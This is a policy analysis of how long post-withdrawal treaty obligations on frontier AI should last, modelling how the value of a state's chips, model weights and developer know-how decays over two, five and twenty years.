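To separate know-how from individual models, Zhang and colleagues followed developers instead of model versions. Each month, they compared each developer's best released model with the average for the five leading developers. Among 22 developers, they found 47 months in which a developer's own release improved its position by at least 0.15 standard deviations, and they tracked how long the advantage lasted.

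The average advantage was 0.51 standard deviations in the month of release, 0.33 after six months and 0.20 after a year. The fitted rate of decay was 0.74 log points a year. It was 0.47 counting only larger jumps and 0.67 counting jumps of every size. The summary range of 0.5 to 0.7 gives know-how a half-life of 12 to 17 months, compared with 11 weeks for a model version, which decays at 3.2 log points a year.

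These estimates are rough. The 90 percent interval around 0.74 runs from 0.17 to 1.42, and the one around 0.47 includes zero. Developers' extra revenue from a jump did not measurably decay within a year, but that estimate is also very uncertain.

The bigger difficulty is that these developers kept hiring, buying chips and releasing models while their rivals caught up, so the measured rate describes know-how in constant use. A withdrawing state with no new chips would probably lose its lead faster. If a survival clause stopped it from releasing models, the better guide might be the formula's result for a developer that stops releasing, 2.07 log points a year (a half-life of four months).

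But all these rates describe a position relative to rivals. Engineers who trained a frontier model in 2026 could still train a similar one in 2030, and probably a better one if they kept up with published research. Some would retire, emigrate or forget details, and the study does not measure how much know-how a state would lose that way.

### What market share leaves out

OpenRouter's customers can switch models unusually easily. The platform doesn't cover large companies with negotiated contracts or the developers' own consumer products. Zhang and colleagues expect companies that have built and tested systems around a particular model to switch more slowly. A ministry or an army would presumably take even longer.

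The speed of decay also depends heavily on what people use the model for.

| Use | Share of classified tokens | Half-life of a frontier version's share |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 51% | 9 weeks |
| Technology | 22% | 14 weeks |
| Science | 10% | 15 weeks |
| Role-play | 10% | 29 weeks |
| Legal | 1% | 22 weeks |
| Health | 1% | 38 weeks |
| Translation | 1% | no decline |

Programming makes up half the traffic, so it largely determines the overall rate. In translation, versions more than a year old still handled 12 percent of the tokens in 2026, compared with 0.2 percent in programming. Translation shows no decline partly because buyers kept adopting each new version for most of its first year, which hid any later fall. An old model may also translate well enough for most purposes. Programming is the closest of these uses to hacking, but none of them resembles a weapons programme.

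Market share also doesn't show how much people still use an old model. Among the frontier versions still on sale after a year, the median version's revenue had fallen by only 8 percent, because total spending on the platform had grown about twelvefold. Prices rarely changed, so customers must have been using these models nearly as much as when they were new.

That figure somewhat understates the decline of old models. It leaves out versions that developers had withdrawn, and under a different definition of the frontier, the fall was 39 percent. OpenRouter's revenue also grew faster than that of the largest developers, and measured against those developers' growth, the fall would have been 67 to 78 percent. Even so, the loss in dollars was much smaller than the loss in share.

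Developers stop serving a model version after a median of 16 months, when its share has fallen to about 1 percent of its peak, but a state with its own copy can keep using it.

### How many months followers trail

Another way to measure a model's relative value is to count the months until someone else matches it. This also indicates how soon a state could get the same ability elsewhere. Several groups have made such comparisons, mostly for hacking skills:

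- Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects its estimates for open and closed models. For cyber capabilities, Epoch AI combines about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly test whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack.
- AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, uses 70 short tasks and a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.
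- CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests a leading Chinese open-weight model on mathematics, science, software and hacking.
- Lyptus Research used 291 hacking tasks, as The Decoder reported.

| Comparison | Ability and date | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight behind closed | Overall, January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
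| Open-weight behind closed | Cyber, 2026 | 5.7 months | The Decoder |
| Open-weight behind closed | Cyber, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Open-weight behind closed | Cyber, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Chinese behind US | Overall, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
| Chinese behind US | Overall, DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 months | CAISI |
| Chinese behind US | Overall, GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months | CAISI |
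| Consumer graphics cards behind the frontier | Overall, August 2025 | 12 months or less | Epoch AI |

Most of these estimates fall between four and eight months, depending on the method. The four-month lag for open-weight models corresponds to 8 points on Epoch AI's capability index. Epoch AI also finds that the frontier gains 14 points a year, a rate at which 8 points would take about seven months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the commentator scaling01 attributes such discrepancies to scores rising in steps as new models are released. A follower's score usually falls between those of two earlier leaders, so the lag depends on which leader one compares it with. Scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth trend to each group, which avoids this problem.

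The gap between the US and China can look tiny when it is measured in test scores instead of time, because a difference of a few percent can represent months of progress. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the difference in performance at around 3 percent in October, the lowest on record.

Lags also change suddenly. Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber capabilities when it appeared in April 2026, according to Epoch AI. AISI put the lag for open-weight models at 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it measured in 2025, but cautions that this figure does not predict how soon they will match Mythos Preview's jump. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could cause Chinese models to fall up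 to nine months behind.

Seven months is a reasonable working figure for both gaps, as long as drafters allow for anything from four to 14.

### A model that can help with an attack

Suppose the withdrawing state's model is good at finding and exploiting software flaws. If it were offered on OpenRouter, it would lose half its market share there within three months, but it could still break into the same systems as before unless someone had fixed the flaws.

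Models well behind the frontier can already do serious damage. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model whose cyber capabilities matched the frontier of six to seven months earlier. Firefox's developers publish the code for security fixes before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 used those fixes to build working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each.

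The Chinese model Kimi K3 is another example. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it far behind the best American models. In a 32-step attack on AISI's simulated network, it reached step 17 on average, while the American models reached 28.5. But it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, and the model started with access to it, so the result applies to small and poorly defended targets, of which there are many.

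An old hacking model becomes less useful as people repair their software, so how quickly it loses value depends on defenders. AISI treats the lag between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare. Polls by Epoch AI and Ipsos in June and September 2026 found no detectable increase in the share of American adults experiencing cyber incidents since the launch of Claude Fable 5. This is mildly reassuring, but three months is a short time, and a hostile state would be more likely to target a power grid than a household.

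A model that can help someone make a pathogen is a harder case, because better AI elsewhere may not stop an attack. This danger doesn't decline until vaccines or other protections arrive, and a clause based on the 12-week half-life would free the state to use the model before then.

### When a restriction on old weights stops mattering

If open-weight models trail the frontier by L months and the state's model is A months old at exit, a ban on using that model limits the state for about L − A months, until it can download an equivalent. For a three-month-old model and a seven-month lag, that is four months. Extending the ban from two years to 20 would make no difference to what the state could do with a model of that quality.

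Commey's constant-rate formula gives a similar result. With an average wait of seven months, the chance that the state still has no equivalent is 18 percent after one year and 3 percent after two. The substitute may also be cheaper to run. AISI paid about $85 for a long simulated attack with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and estimated that one with GLM-5.2 would cost $46.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends four months' notice of withdrawal because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months. Drafters could similarly base the survival period for weights on the open-weight lag, but only if the open-weight substitute is equivalent.

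A newer model has to match the old one in the dangerous ability itself, and overall scores are a poor guide to that. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about six months behind the American frontier overall but only four months behind in hacking. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 at building attacks on a browser component, but it didn't gain full control of the target in any of the 41 tasks. The best American models did so in 20 tasks on average.

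None of these comparisons gives a lag for biological weapons. CAISI's biology test of GLM-5.2 measured how readily and in how much detail it answered sensitive questions, but not whether the answers were right. A government might also have trained its model further on secret weapons data, in which case no public model may ever match it.

The state must also be able to run the substitute. A state with a million chips could do this easily. Based on Epoch AI's 2025 estimate, a state left with only a few graphics cards might have to wait up to a year after an ability first appears at the frontier before it could run a model with that ability.

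How quickly a ban on old weights loses its value depends most on whether developers keep releasing strong models openly. The leading open-weight models tested in 2026 came from Chinese companies. If China joined an agreement that banned such releases, or its companies decided to keep their best models private, equivalent open models could stop appearing, and the ban on the old weights would keep its value for much longer.

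Once an equivalent model is available to download, though, nobody can recall it. AISI points out that people can copy it, remove its safeguards and run it where no one can monitor them. Restrictions on the state's chips and training runs still matter after that, because they stop the state from building a model more dangerous than the ones anyone can download.

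## Two, five and twenty years at today's rates

Suppose the state left at the end of 2025 with its million H100-equivalents, a newly released frontier model and the staff who built it. Its chips fail at 0.04 log points a year (d), the world's stock of chips grows at 0.92 (g), and algorithms improve at 1.1 (a). Its model loses market share at 3.2 log points a year, and its developers' lead over their rivals shrinks at 0.5 to 0.7.

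### What is left at each date

Growth in the world's stock does most of the damage to the state's share. At 2.5-fold a year, it cuts a fixed share by a factor of about 6 in two years (2.5²) and 98 in five (2.5⁵). Chip failures raise those factors to about 7 and 120:

share after two years = 5% × exp(−0.96 × 2) ≈ 0.7%

share after five years = 5% × exp(−0.96 × 5) ≈ 0.04%

The state loses few chips in two years and still has about 920,000. But when sales grow this fast, as Epoch AI notes, the last two years of shipments make up a large majority of the world's computing power. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom alone shipped Google's TPU chips with the capacity of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, which is about twice the state's whole stock.

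Absolute ability moves the other way, because better algorithms outweigh the failures:

ability after two years = exp((1.1 − 0.04) × 2) ≈ 8 times the level at exit

ability after five years = exp((1.1 − 0.04) × 5) ≈ 200 times the level at exit

If a training run needed the state's whole chip stock for 90 days at exit, the state could get the same result in about 11 days after two years and 11 hours after five.

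| Asset and measure | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, relative: share of world capacity (5% at exit) | 0.7% (0.4–1.0%) | 0.04% (0.01–0.09%) | effectively zero |
| Chips, absolute: how many chips at exit could have done the same (1 million at exit) | 8.3 million (2.3–92 million) | 200 million (8 million–81 billion) | no credible figure |
| Model version, relative: part of its revenue share kept | 0.2% (0.1–0.8%) | under 0.001% | effectively zero |
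| Model version, absolute | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| Know-how, relative: part of the lead kept | 25–37% (6–71%) | 3–8% (0.1–43%) | under 0.01% (up to 3%) |
| Know-how, absolute | not measured, probably mostly kept | not measured | not measured |

The ranges for the chips' share combine the extremes of d and g, while those for their absolute ability come from varying only a. The bracketed figures for know-how use the 90 percent interval around Zhang and colleagues' estimate of the decay rate, 0.17 to 1.42 log points a year. They followed developers' leads for only a year, so every figure in that row is an extrapolation. The formula gives a 1.6-billion-fold increase in the chips' absolute ability after 20 years, which mainly shows that it is unreliable over that length of time.

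The state's lag behind the frontier grows more slowly than its share shrinks. At these rates, the lag formula gives 0.96/2.02, or about 0.48 years of lag for each year since exit. The state would be 11 months behind after two years and 2.4 years behind after five. But the formula assumes that the largest training runs use a constant fraction of the world's chips, and that fraction has been growing lately. Epoch AI finds that the computation used in frontier training runs has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or 1.61 log points a year. Replacing g with 1.61 raises the lag to 15 months after two years and three years after five.

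That faster growth cannot last. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives an example in which the top two developers start with 20 percent of the world's capacity and grow a third faster than the world as a whole. They double their share in two and a half years and hold about 80 percent within five. After that, they can grow only about as fast as the world's stock, and the lower lag formula applies again.

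### Which inputs matter most

If the drafters regard 0.5 percent of world capacity as harmless, the state's share falls to that level after ln 10/0.96, or 2.4 years. Across the range of g, the time runs from 2.7 years (g = 0.8) to 1.9 years (g = 1.2). Varying d across its range changes the time by about ten weeks. Lowering the harmless share to 0.05 percent adds 2.4 years. So for relative value, the drafters' judgement about what is harmless matters more than either measured rate.

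In absolute terms, the state's ability depends far more on a than on anything else. After five years, it is between 8 and 81,000 times its level at exit, depending on a. Varying d across its full range only moves the central figure between about 156 and 233. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* has the same difficulty in estimating whether AI research could keep speeding itself up on a fixed stock of chips. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would resolve 45 percent of that uncertainty, compared with 24 percent for all the other inputs together.

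The direction of change is much more certain than its size. The state's ability would shrink only if algorithmic progress fell below about 4 percent a year. Ho and colleagues compared models trained with similar amounts of computation at different dates, which is close to the situation of a state with a fixed stock of chips. Capability rose by 0.1 to 1.6 units a year on their scale, with a median of about 0.4. They had very little data, but even the lowest figure is an increase.

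Some of the measured progress may come from growing scale, as Gundlach and colleagues argue, and a state with a fixed stock of chips would not benefit from that part. Byrnes's estimate for core algorithms alone, 30 percent a year, is a reasonable low case. Even at that rate, the state's chips could do about three times as much five years after exit as they could at exit.

### The case for two years

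The argument for a short period starts from the trained model, because the state can use it on the day it leaves:

1. A model's value depends on what others have.
2. Within two years, others have much better models.
3. Well before then, anyone can download an equivalent.
4. Restricting the state for longer therefore protects nobody.

The market data easily support the claim about better models. Zhang and colleagues found that the median version's revenue share falls to a hundredth of its peak after 12 months. Downloadable equivalents also arrive quickly. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put open-weight models four months behind closed ones, a slightly wider gap than in October 2025. Even if the gap were three times as wide, open-weight equivalents would arrive within two years. The weakest claim is that a model's value depends on what others have. This is false for a model that can help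 make a pathogen, and the claim holds less well for some other uses too. If a version's share of health questions kept its 38-week half-life, about 15 percent of that share would remain after two years.

The main objection to a two-year period is that a withdrawing state also keeps its chips, and it can choose when to buy them. A government that planned to withdraw would have good reason to buy the newest design it could get just before it left. The median design stays in use for frontier training for 3.9 years after release, so a two-year period would end with nearly two years of that use left. Even the shortest-lived of the five recent designs that Epoch AI studied lasted 2.3 years.

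A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about 2.1 years to build, so if the clause let the state start building on the day it withdrew, the site could be ready about a month after its obligations ended. Its developers would then still have a quarter to a third of their original lead.

### The case for five years

A five-year period suits a treaty concerned with competition at the frontier. The longest frontier lifespan among the five recent designs was 4.5 years, so five years would cover the time at the frontier of even a chip released on the day of exit. The timescale in Nvidia's sales history is similar. At past growth rates, a generation of its chips falls below half of the computing power of all Nvidia chips about four years after release, according to Epoch AI.

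The argument also depends on the state's know-how having lost most of its relative value. At the central rates, 3 to 8 percent of the lead remains after five years. This is the weakest part of the argument, because the interval for that share runs from almost nothing to 43 percent.

The old chips would also be cheap to replace after five years, which is another reason to stop there. Matching a million H100s with newer GB300s cost about $11 billion in 2025. If computing power per dollar keeps rising by 49 percent a year, the same capacity will cost about $1.5 billion five years later. A state free to buy chips by then would gain little from the release of its old ones, unless other countries still refused to sell to it.

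A five-year period would free the state when it had 0.04 percent of the world's capacity and about 200 times its original ability to train models. Someone who worries about a race between great powers could accept that, but for anyone worried about a model that can design a pathogen or that nobody can control, the obligations would end just as they became more important. More precise measurements would not answer this objection, because every argument for five years concerns the state's position relative to others.

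### The case for twenty years

Twenty years is longer than any of the relative measures requires. At the slowest end of the interval for know-how, 3 percent of the lead would remain. The reason to want such a long period has to be absolute ability:

1. Some AI systems would be catastrophic whatever anyone else had.
2. The means to build or run them do not fade on their own.
3. Other countries cannot confirm that the state has given them up.
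4. The obligations should therefore last for as long as the danger does.

*The Closing Window* best supports the claim about confirmation. Once other states know that a model exists, its owner may be unable to prove that it has deleted every copy, even if it has. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on one consumer hard drive. A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train can run on only a few. The state would therefore need few working chips in 2045 to use a model it had hidden in 2025. At the central failure rate it would have about 450,000 left, though nobody has run modern AI chips for anywhere near 20 years.

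This argument gives no reason to choose 20 years in particular. If a is still larger than d after 20 years, the state's ability is still growing, and the same reasoning would justify 30 years or 50. The figure comes from the Energy Charter Treaty, where it protects investors. None of these rates measures progress in defences, so a drafter who defended 20 years as enough time to develop vaccines and secure important software would be relying on a separate forecast.

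There are also no data to support projections over 20 years. The H100 came out in 2022, and the oldest frontier models on sale in Zhang and colleagues' data are less than three years old. The growth rate of computing will probably change long before 2045. Epoch AI thinks that once the leading developers have taken up most of the world's spare capacity, their computing could keep growing fourfold a year only if AI dramatically sped up growth across the whole economy. Either the growth rate falls within a few years or the economy becomes very different, and today's value of g would be a poor guide in both cases.

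### Why one period suits none of the three assets

If the drafters want restrictions to last until each asset has lost nine-tenths of its relative value, the period should be about nine months for a model version, 2.4 years for chips, and 3.3 to 4.6 years for know-how. A two-year period would be more than twice as long as necessary for the model version and about half as long as necessary for know-how. A five-year period would keep the state under restrictions on a model for more than four years after the model had lost nearly all its market.

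Averaging the three time spans would not help, because the state uses its assets in different combinations. It needs both chips and know-how to train a new model, so its relative position is weak once either has lost its value. It can run its old model with the weights and only a few chips, so the size of its remaining chip stock hardly matters. A single period long enough to cover the most lasting danger would be too long for everything else.

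The mismatch is worse if value is measured in absolute terms. The weights can do exactly what they could when the state withdrew, the chips can do more each year as algorithms improve, and nobody has measured how quickly a team forgets what it knows. None of the three provides an end date for the obligations, let alone a common one.

### If the state keeps buying chips

The chip figures assume that the state buys no more chips. Buying the same number each year would raise its share only modestly. A state that added a million H100-equivalents every year would have about 5.3 million after five years, but the world would have nearly 2 billion. Its share would fall to 0.5 percent after 4.2 years instead of 2.4. But its absolute ability would be more than six times that of a state that bought nothing.

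The relative result also fails if the state's purchases keep growing. A stock that doubles every year, net of chip failures, loses share at only 0.92 − 0.69 = 0.23 log points a year, so its share takes about ten years to fall to 0.5 percent. If the stock grows as fast as the world's, its share never falls, and no survival period is long enough.

Chip factories therefore matter more than chips. *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, a commentary on a draft treaty, says an AI chip typically lasts only a few years, which is true of its market life, but the chip can physically work for much longer. The commentary gives sounder advice on factories. It recommends tighter limits on chipmaking equipment than on chips, because a country could join the treaty, build up a supply chain and then withdraw with many years of production ahead of it. For such a state, the calculation should start when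 its factories stop producing chips rather than when it withdraws.

### Too long or too short

The other parties can agree to end an overly long period early, but they can't extend one that is too short without the consent of a state that has just left. Some of the harm from too short a period would also be permanent. *The Closing Window* classes the development or release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, and recommends caution because governments may not know when they have passed the point of no return. Scher and colleagues want barriers to withdrawal because one state leaving to race towards superintelligence could lead others to follow.

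The most serious drawback of a long survival period is that some governments would refuse to join the agreement. With 12 months' notice and a 20-year survival period, a government would still have some obligations for 21 years after giving notice. A clause that keeps a country with millions of chips out of the agreement could do more harm than one that expires a few years too early.

Over 20 years, a country outside the agreement might also overtake a state that is still bound. Finke suggests that a plea of changed circumstances could succeed, and that a likely case is one where a non-member has a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members. Even if the plea failed, the state would be under great pressure to break its obligations.

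A standard result from inventory planning shows how to weigh these harms when choosing the length. Let S be the harm from each year the period falls short, and L the harm from each year it runs too long. The best period has a probability of S/(S + L) of being long enough. If the two harms are equal, this is the median estimate of the length needed. If a missing year does 19 times as much harm as a surplus one, the drafters should choose a period that is 95 percent likely to be long enough.

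Such caution makes little difference for the chips' relative value. The time needed to reach 0.5 percent of world capacity ranges only from 1.8 to 2.8 years, so three years would cover nearly all of it. Caution makes a large difference for know-how, because a lead takes 13.5 years to lose nine-tenths of its value at the slow end of its interval, compared with 3.3 to 4.6 years at the central rates. The rule can't be used to set a survival period for absolute ability, because no number of years is likely to be enough while algorithms improve faster than chips fail.

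## If the agreement itself slows progress

All the rates so far come from an unrestrained race, in which companies bought as many chips as they could and trained larger models each year. An agreement that worked would change those conditions, and with them the survival period it needs:

1. Old chips lose relative value mainly because other countries keep adding new ones.
2. The agreement limits how many new ones they add.
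3. Old chips therefore lose relative value more slowly.
4. A withdrawing state stays strong for longer, so the survival period has to be longer too.

Old chips lose relative value mainly because the world's stock grows. The example state's share of world capacity shrinks by 0.96 log points a year, and growth in the world's stock accounts for 0.92 of that. Whether an agreement limits new chips depends on its terms. The MIRI draft would let the United States and China jointly cap annual chip production. Scher and colleagues want such a cap to allow the replacement of ageing chips and "modest expansion", but to prevent a build-up that would help a state develop superintelligence quickly after withdrawing. Their draft also restricts research into more powerful or more efficient AI chips.

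### A frozen stock of chips

Suppose the members make only enough chips to replace those that fail. The world's stock then stays the same size (g is zero), and the state's share falls only as its own chips fail. With d at 0.04, its million chips fall from 5 percent of world capacity to 4.1 percent after five years and 2.2 percent after 20. In the race, they would have fallen to 0.04 percent after five years.

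| What the other countries do | g | State's share halves in | Share falls from 5% to 0.5% in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep racing | 0.92 | 9 months | 2.4 years |
| Spend a constant amount on better and better chips | 0.40 | 19 months | 5.2 years |
| Expand the stock by about 10 percent a year | 0.10 | 5 years | 16 years |
| Replace failed chips only | 0 | 17 years | 58 years |
| Make no chips at all | −0.04 | never | never |

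The last row could apply in practice, because Scher and colleagues say an agreement could ban chip production if monitoring it proved infeasible. Everyone's chips would then fail at about the same rate, so the state would keep its 5 percent share indefinitely.

Whether d is 0.01 or 0.09 hardly matters in a race, but it matters more than anything else when the stock is frozen, because the time to reach 0.5 percent is 230 years at the lower value and 26 at the higher. No government would sign a clause based on a number this uncertain, and nobody has the data to defend a specific value.

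At the replacement rates on the Delta system, about 0.4 to 0.8 percent a year, 85 to 93 percent of the chips would still work after twenty years. That estimate is probably too high, because failures may rise with age, as they did on the Titan supercomputer.

Spare parts are the other difficulty. Nvidia cannot legally repair or replace the advanced chips that the United States bars from China, and about a dozen small companies have taken over the work, according to BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025). One company repairs up to 500 chips a month. Industry sources said some A100s and H100s had run around the clock for years and were failing more often. They also said a GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair.

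That sounds much worse than the Delta figures, but a chip that needs repair is not lost. The shops mostly fix fans, circuit boards and memory, and one charges $1,400 to $2,800 per chip. They have an incentive to overstate demand for repairs. Still, their existence suggests that a state without a supplier could keep many of its chips running if it could find parts. Broken chips are one source of parts, and the MIRI draft forbids members to salvage them without permission. It treats a broken chip as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction, so a state that withdrew with a store of broken chips would have parts to repair its other chips.

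### Old chips in China

China is the closest thing to a test of what happens to old chips when new ones are hard to get. The United States banned sales of the A100 and H100 there in September 2022. Chinese buyers still want the A100, which suggests that the existence of newer chips elsewhere isn't enough to make old ones worthless.

Chinese buyers still want the five-year-old A100. By June 2026, servers with the chip had tripled in price in China, to as much as $82,000 (James 2026, *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*). If such a server holds the usual eight chips, that is about $10,000 a chip, compared with $1,900 for a used A100 on eBay in March. The server price includes other parts, and its chips may have more memory, but these are unlikely to explain a fivefold gap. Buyers were also adapting gaming GPUs for AI.

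New chips have become more expensive too. At the end of April, a server with eight Nvidia B300s cost about $1 million in China (The Standard, *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*), compared with a usual American price of about $400,000 (OODA Loop, *Nvidia's banned AI chips double in price on China's black market*). By late November, sellers in China were asking up to $3.4 million, five to six times the American price (Ferreira 2026, *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*).

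Export controls alone did not produce these prices. In 2024, under the same ban, renting a server with eight A100s cost about $6 an hour in China and $10 in the United States, according to GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*. Smuggled chips were plentiful then. Prices in China rose after the United States cracked down on smuggling and Chinese customs held up imports, which suggests that prices depend on how many chips actually arrive.

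The comparison with a treaty is loose for several reasons:

- **The supply never stopped.** Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, that it could legally sell in China. American prosecutors accused employees of one server maker of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, as Epoch AI recounts.
- **Chinese companies could rent chips abroad.** That route is now narrowing, according to Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*.
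- **China caused part of the shortage itself.** In November, hundreds of thousands of Nvidia H200s sat unused in Hong Kong because Beijing would not let them in, according to the Russian news site CNews' *Парадоксы мировой чиповой войны* (2026).
- **Demand rose everywhere.** Chip rents also went up in the United States in 2026, and Ferreira's figures imply an American server price of $570,000 to $680,000, well above the earlier $400,000.

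The Chinese case is good evidence that people keep using and repairing old chips when they can't easily replace them. This supports using physical life for d and counts against the claim that chips become useless after three years. It is weak evidence about a frozen world stock, because the rest of the world kept buying new chips and China's old ones became a smaller share of the total. It also can't show whether a chip will last 20 years, since the A100 is only six years old.

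### Whether limits on computation slow research

The absolute value of a frozen stock of chips would still change with algorithmic progress. Researchers disagree about how much a limit on computation would slow that progress.

The case that it would slow a great deal comes from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They study the time horizon, meaning the length of the software tasks (measured by how long a person needs) that an AI agent completes half the time. It doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In their model:

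growth in time horizon = c · (growth in training computation + growth in algorithmic efficiency)

growth in algorithmic efficiency = (λ/β) · growth in computation for experiments

Here c is a constant, λ is how much extra experiments speed up research, and β is how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If all computation grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast.

If the computation for experiments stopped growing altogether, progress would fade gradually. Solving their research equation for that case, with a as the rate of progress when the freeze begins, gives:

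gain in efficiency after T years = (1 + β · a · T)^(1/β)

With a at 1.1, and β set to 1 for illustration, algorithms would be 6.5 times as efficient after five years and 23 times after 20. If progress stayed at a constant rate of 1.1, they would be 245 times as efficient after five years. With the slowdown, algorithmic progress would take about 24 years to fall below the rate at which chips fail. If the state had left when the freeze began and had access to the same methods, its absolute ability would peak at that point, at about ten times its original level.

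The model assumes that research depends on computation for experiments and not on people or AI systems doing the thinking. Whitfill and colleagues tested a different part of the model and found that the time horizon rose fairly steadily with training computation in two families of AI models. That supports the formula for the time horizon, but it doesn't show that researchers need more chips to keep finding new ideas.

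*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the computation behind each original paper. Barnett, who also co-wrote the MIRI draft, found that about half would have been possible with only eight H100s, or with no more computation than it took to train GPT-2. A quarter needed almost no computation, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics.

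These figures understate the computation needed to develop an innovation because they leave out failed experiments and most of the later testing at large scale. But researchers with fewer chips would presumably use them more carefully. The computation needed is also rising quickly. If past trends continue, the typical innovation that needs substantial computation will take about 10^24 FLOP by 2028, which is the MIRI draft's limit for a single training run. A cap at that level would then slow research more than Barnett's historical figures suggest.

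A cap would also end the gains that come only from increasing scale, which Gundlach and colleagues suggest may be most of the measured progress. At small scales, they estimate a total gain of less than a hundredfold from 2012 to 2023, or at most about 1.5-fold a year. Developers training at 10^24 FLOP would keep the benefits they have already gained from scale.

A cap would probably slow algorithmic progress but not stop it. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) similarly argues that even if the world's total computing power stopped growing, researchers could still improve models with methods that don't depend on it. For an agreement that limits only training, a reasonable range for *a* is 0.4 to 1.1 log points a year.

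### Two designs compared

Finke assumes an agreement that caps only the computation used to train a model. He expects better data and algorithms to keep improving models under such a cap. Companies could also keep buying chips to run their models and small experiments, so g might stay close to its present level. The MIRI draft also limits training, but it can limit chip production too, and it restricts research into better training methods. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only methods on an approved list.

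| Asset | Race | Cap on training only | MIRI draft, if it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, share of world capacity | Halves in 9 months | Halves in about 9 months if chip sales keep growing | Halves in 5 to 17 years |
| Chips, absolute ability | Grows about 2.9-fold a year | Grows about 1.4- to 2.9-fold a year | Roughly constant, then falls as chips fail |
| Model version, relative value | Halves in about 3 months | Halves in about 7 to 19 months | Stays high while nobody can train a better model |
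| Know-how, lead over others | Halves in 12 to 17 months | Probably lasts longer | Others have little chance to catch up, but everyone may forget |

The figures for a model version under a training cap are rough. They assume the cap stops the fivefold yearly growth in training computation and slows the improvement of rivals' models proportionally. With threefold algorithmic gains, rivals would improve at about 40 percent of their former pace. Under Zhang and colleagues' formula, that would lengthen the half-life of a model's market share to about seven months.

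That calculation suits Finke's proposal, because he has in mind a limit near what one American data centre contributes to a current frontier training run. The MIRI limit is much lower. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it by mid-2025. Suppose the state's old model took 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the limit. Nobody could then train an equally capable model from scratch within the limit until algorithms became a hundred times as efficient. That would take 4.2 years if efficiency tripled every year and about 11 years if it grew 1.5-fold a year. It would never happen if the research ban worked perfectly.

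A restriction on the old weights would therefore stay useful for far longer than seven months, the current lag between open and closed models. The exception is models that already had a publicly downloadable equivalent before the agreement began. For those, the MIRI draft relies on its limit on post-training.

Know-how is harder to predict. If the agreement capped only training, engineers would keep practising, and developing some skills for very large runs takes many chips but little total computation. ZeRO, a method on Barnett's list for splitting a model across chips, needed hardware equal to about 50 H100s but almost no training. A research ban would let more of this knowledge fade, but it might also leave scientists out of work and tempted to join a state that had withdrawn. Scher and colleagues cite an international centre, set up in 1994, that kept former Soviet weapons scientists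 employed on peaceful projects.

### When the state leaves and the others stay capped

In the cases discussed so far, the state's relative value declines, quickly or slowly. It could also jump once the state has no surviving obligations, because the state would then be free of the training limit that still binds the remaining members.

If the members stayed within the MIRI limit of 10^24 FLOP and tripled their algorithmic efficiency every year, they would need seven and a half years to match what the state's million chips could train in 90 days. The state could exceed the limit in the same 90 days with any stock larger than about 260 H100s running at half speed. The 0.5 percent of world capacity that seemed harmless in a race is about 100,000 chips, far more than the state would need to exceed the limit.

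The state could also resume research that the members had given up. Suppose the members' chip stock and algorithms do not change, while the state's algorithms improve by 0.45 log points a year, the low estimate for public methods. Net of chip failures, the state's effective compute would double relative to the members' about every 20 months.

A survival clause that keeps the state under the same training limit prevents this, but only until the clause expires. After five years, the state's surviving chips could complete a training run about 3,200 times the limit in 90 days. After 20 years, they could still complete one about 1,700 times the limit in the same time. If the members' limit hadn't changed, the extra 15 years would have delayed the jump but reduced it by only about half.

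The members could respond by lifting the limit. They hold 19 times as many chips as the state in the example, so they could then train larger models than it could. In an emergency, the MIRI draft allows its technical body to change the thresholds immediately for 30 days, after which the change needs the approval of the United States and China. But lifting the limit would bring back the race that the agreement is meant to prevent. If the members kept the limit, they would have to rely on sanctions or the draft's Protective Actions.

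Finke's higher limit would make the jump smaller, since a state with a million chips might start about level with the members. It could then pull ahead by training for longer or adding sites. His four-month notice period would not help much, because it is based on a rival that still has to build its data centre, and a former member could have one running on the day it left.

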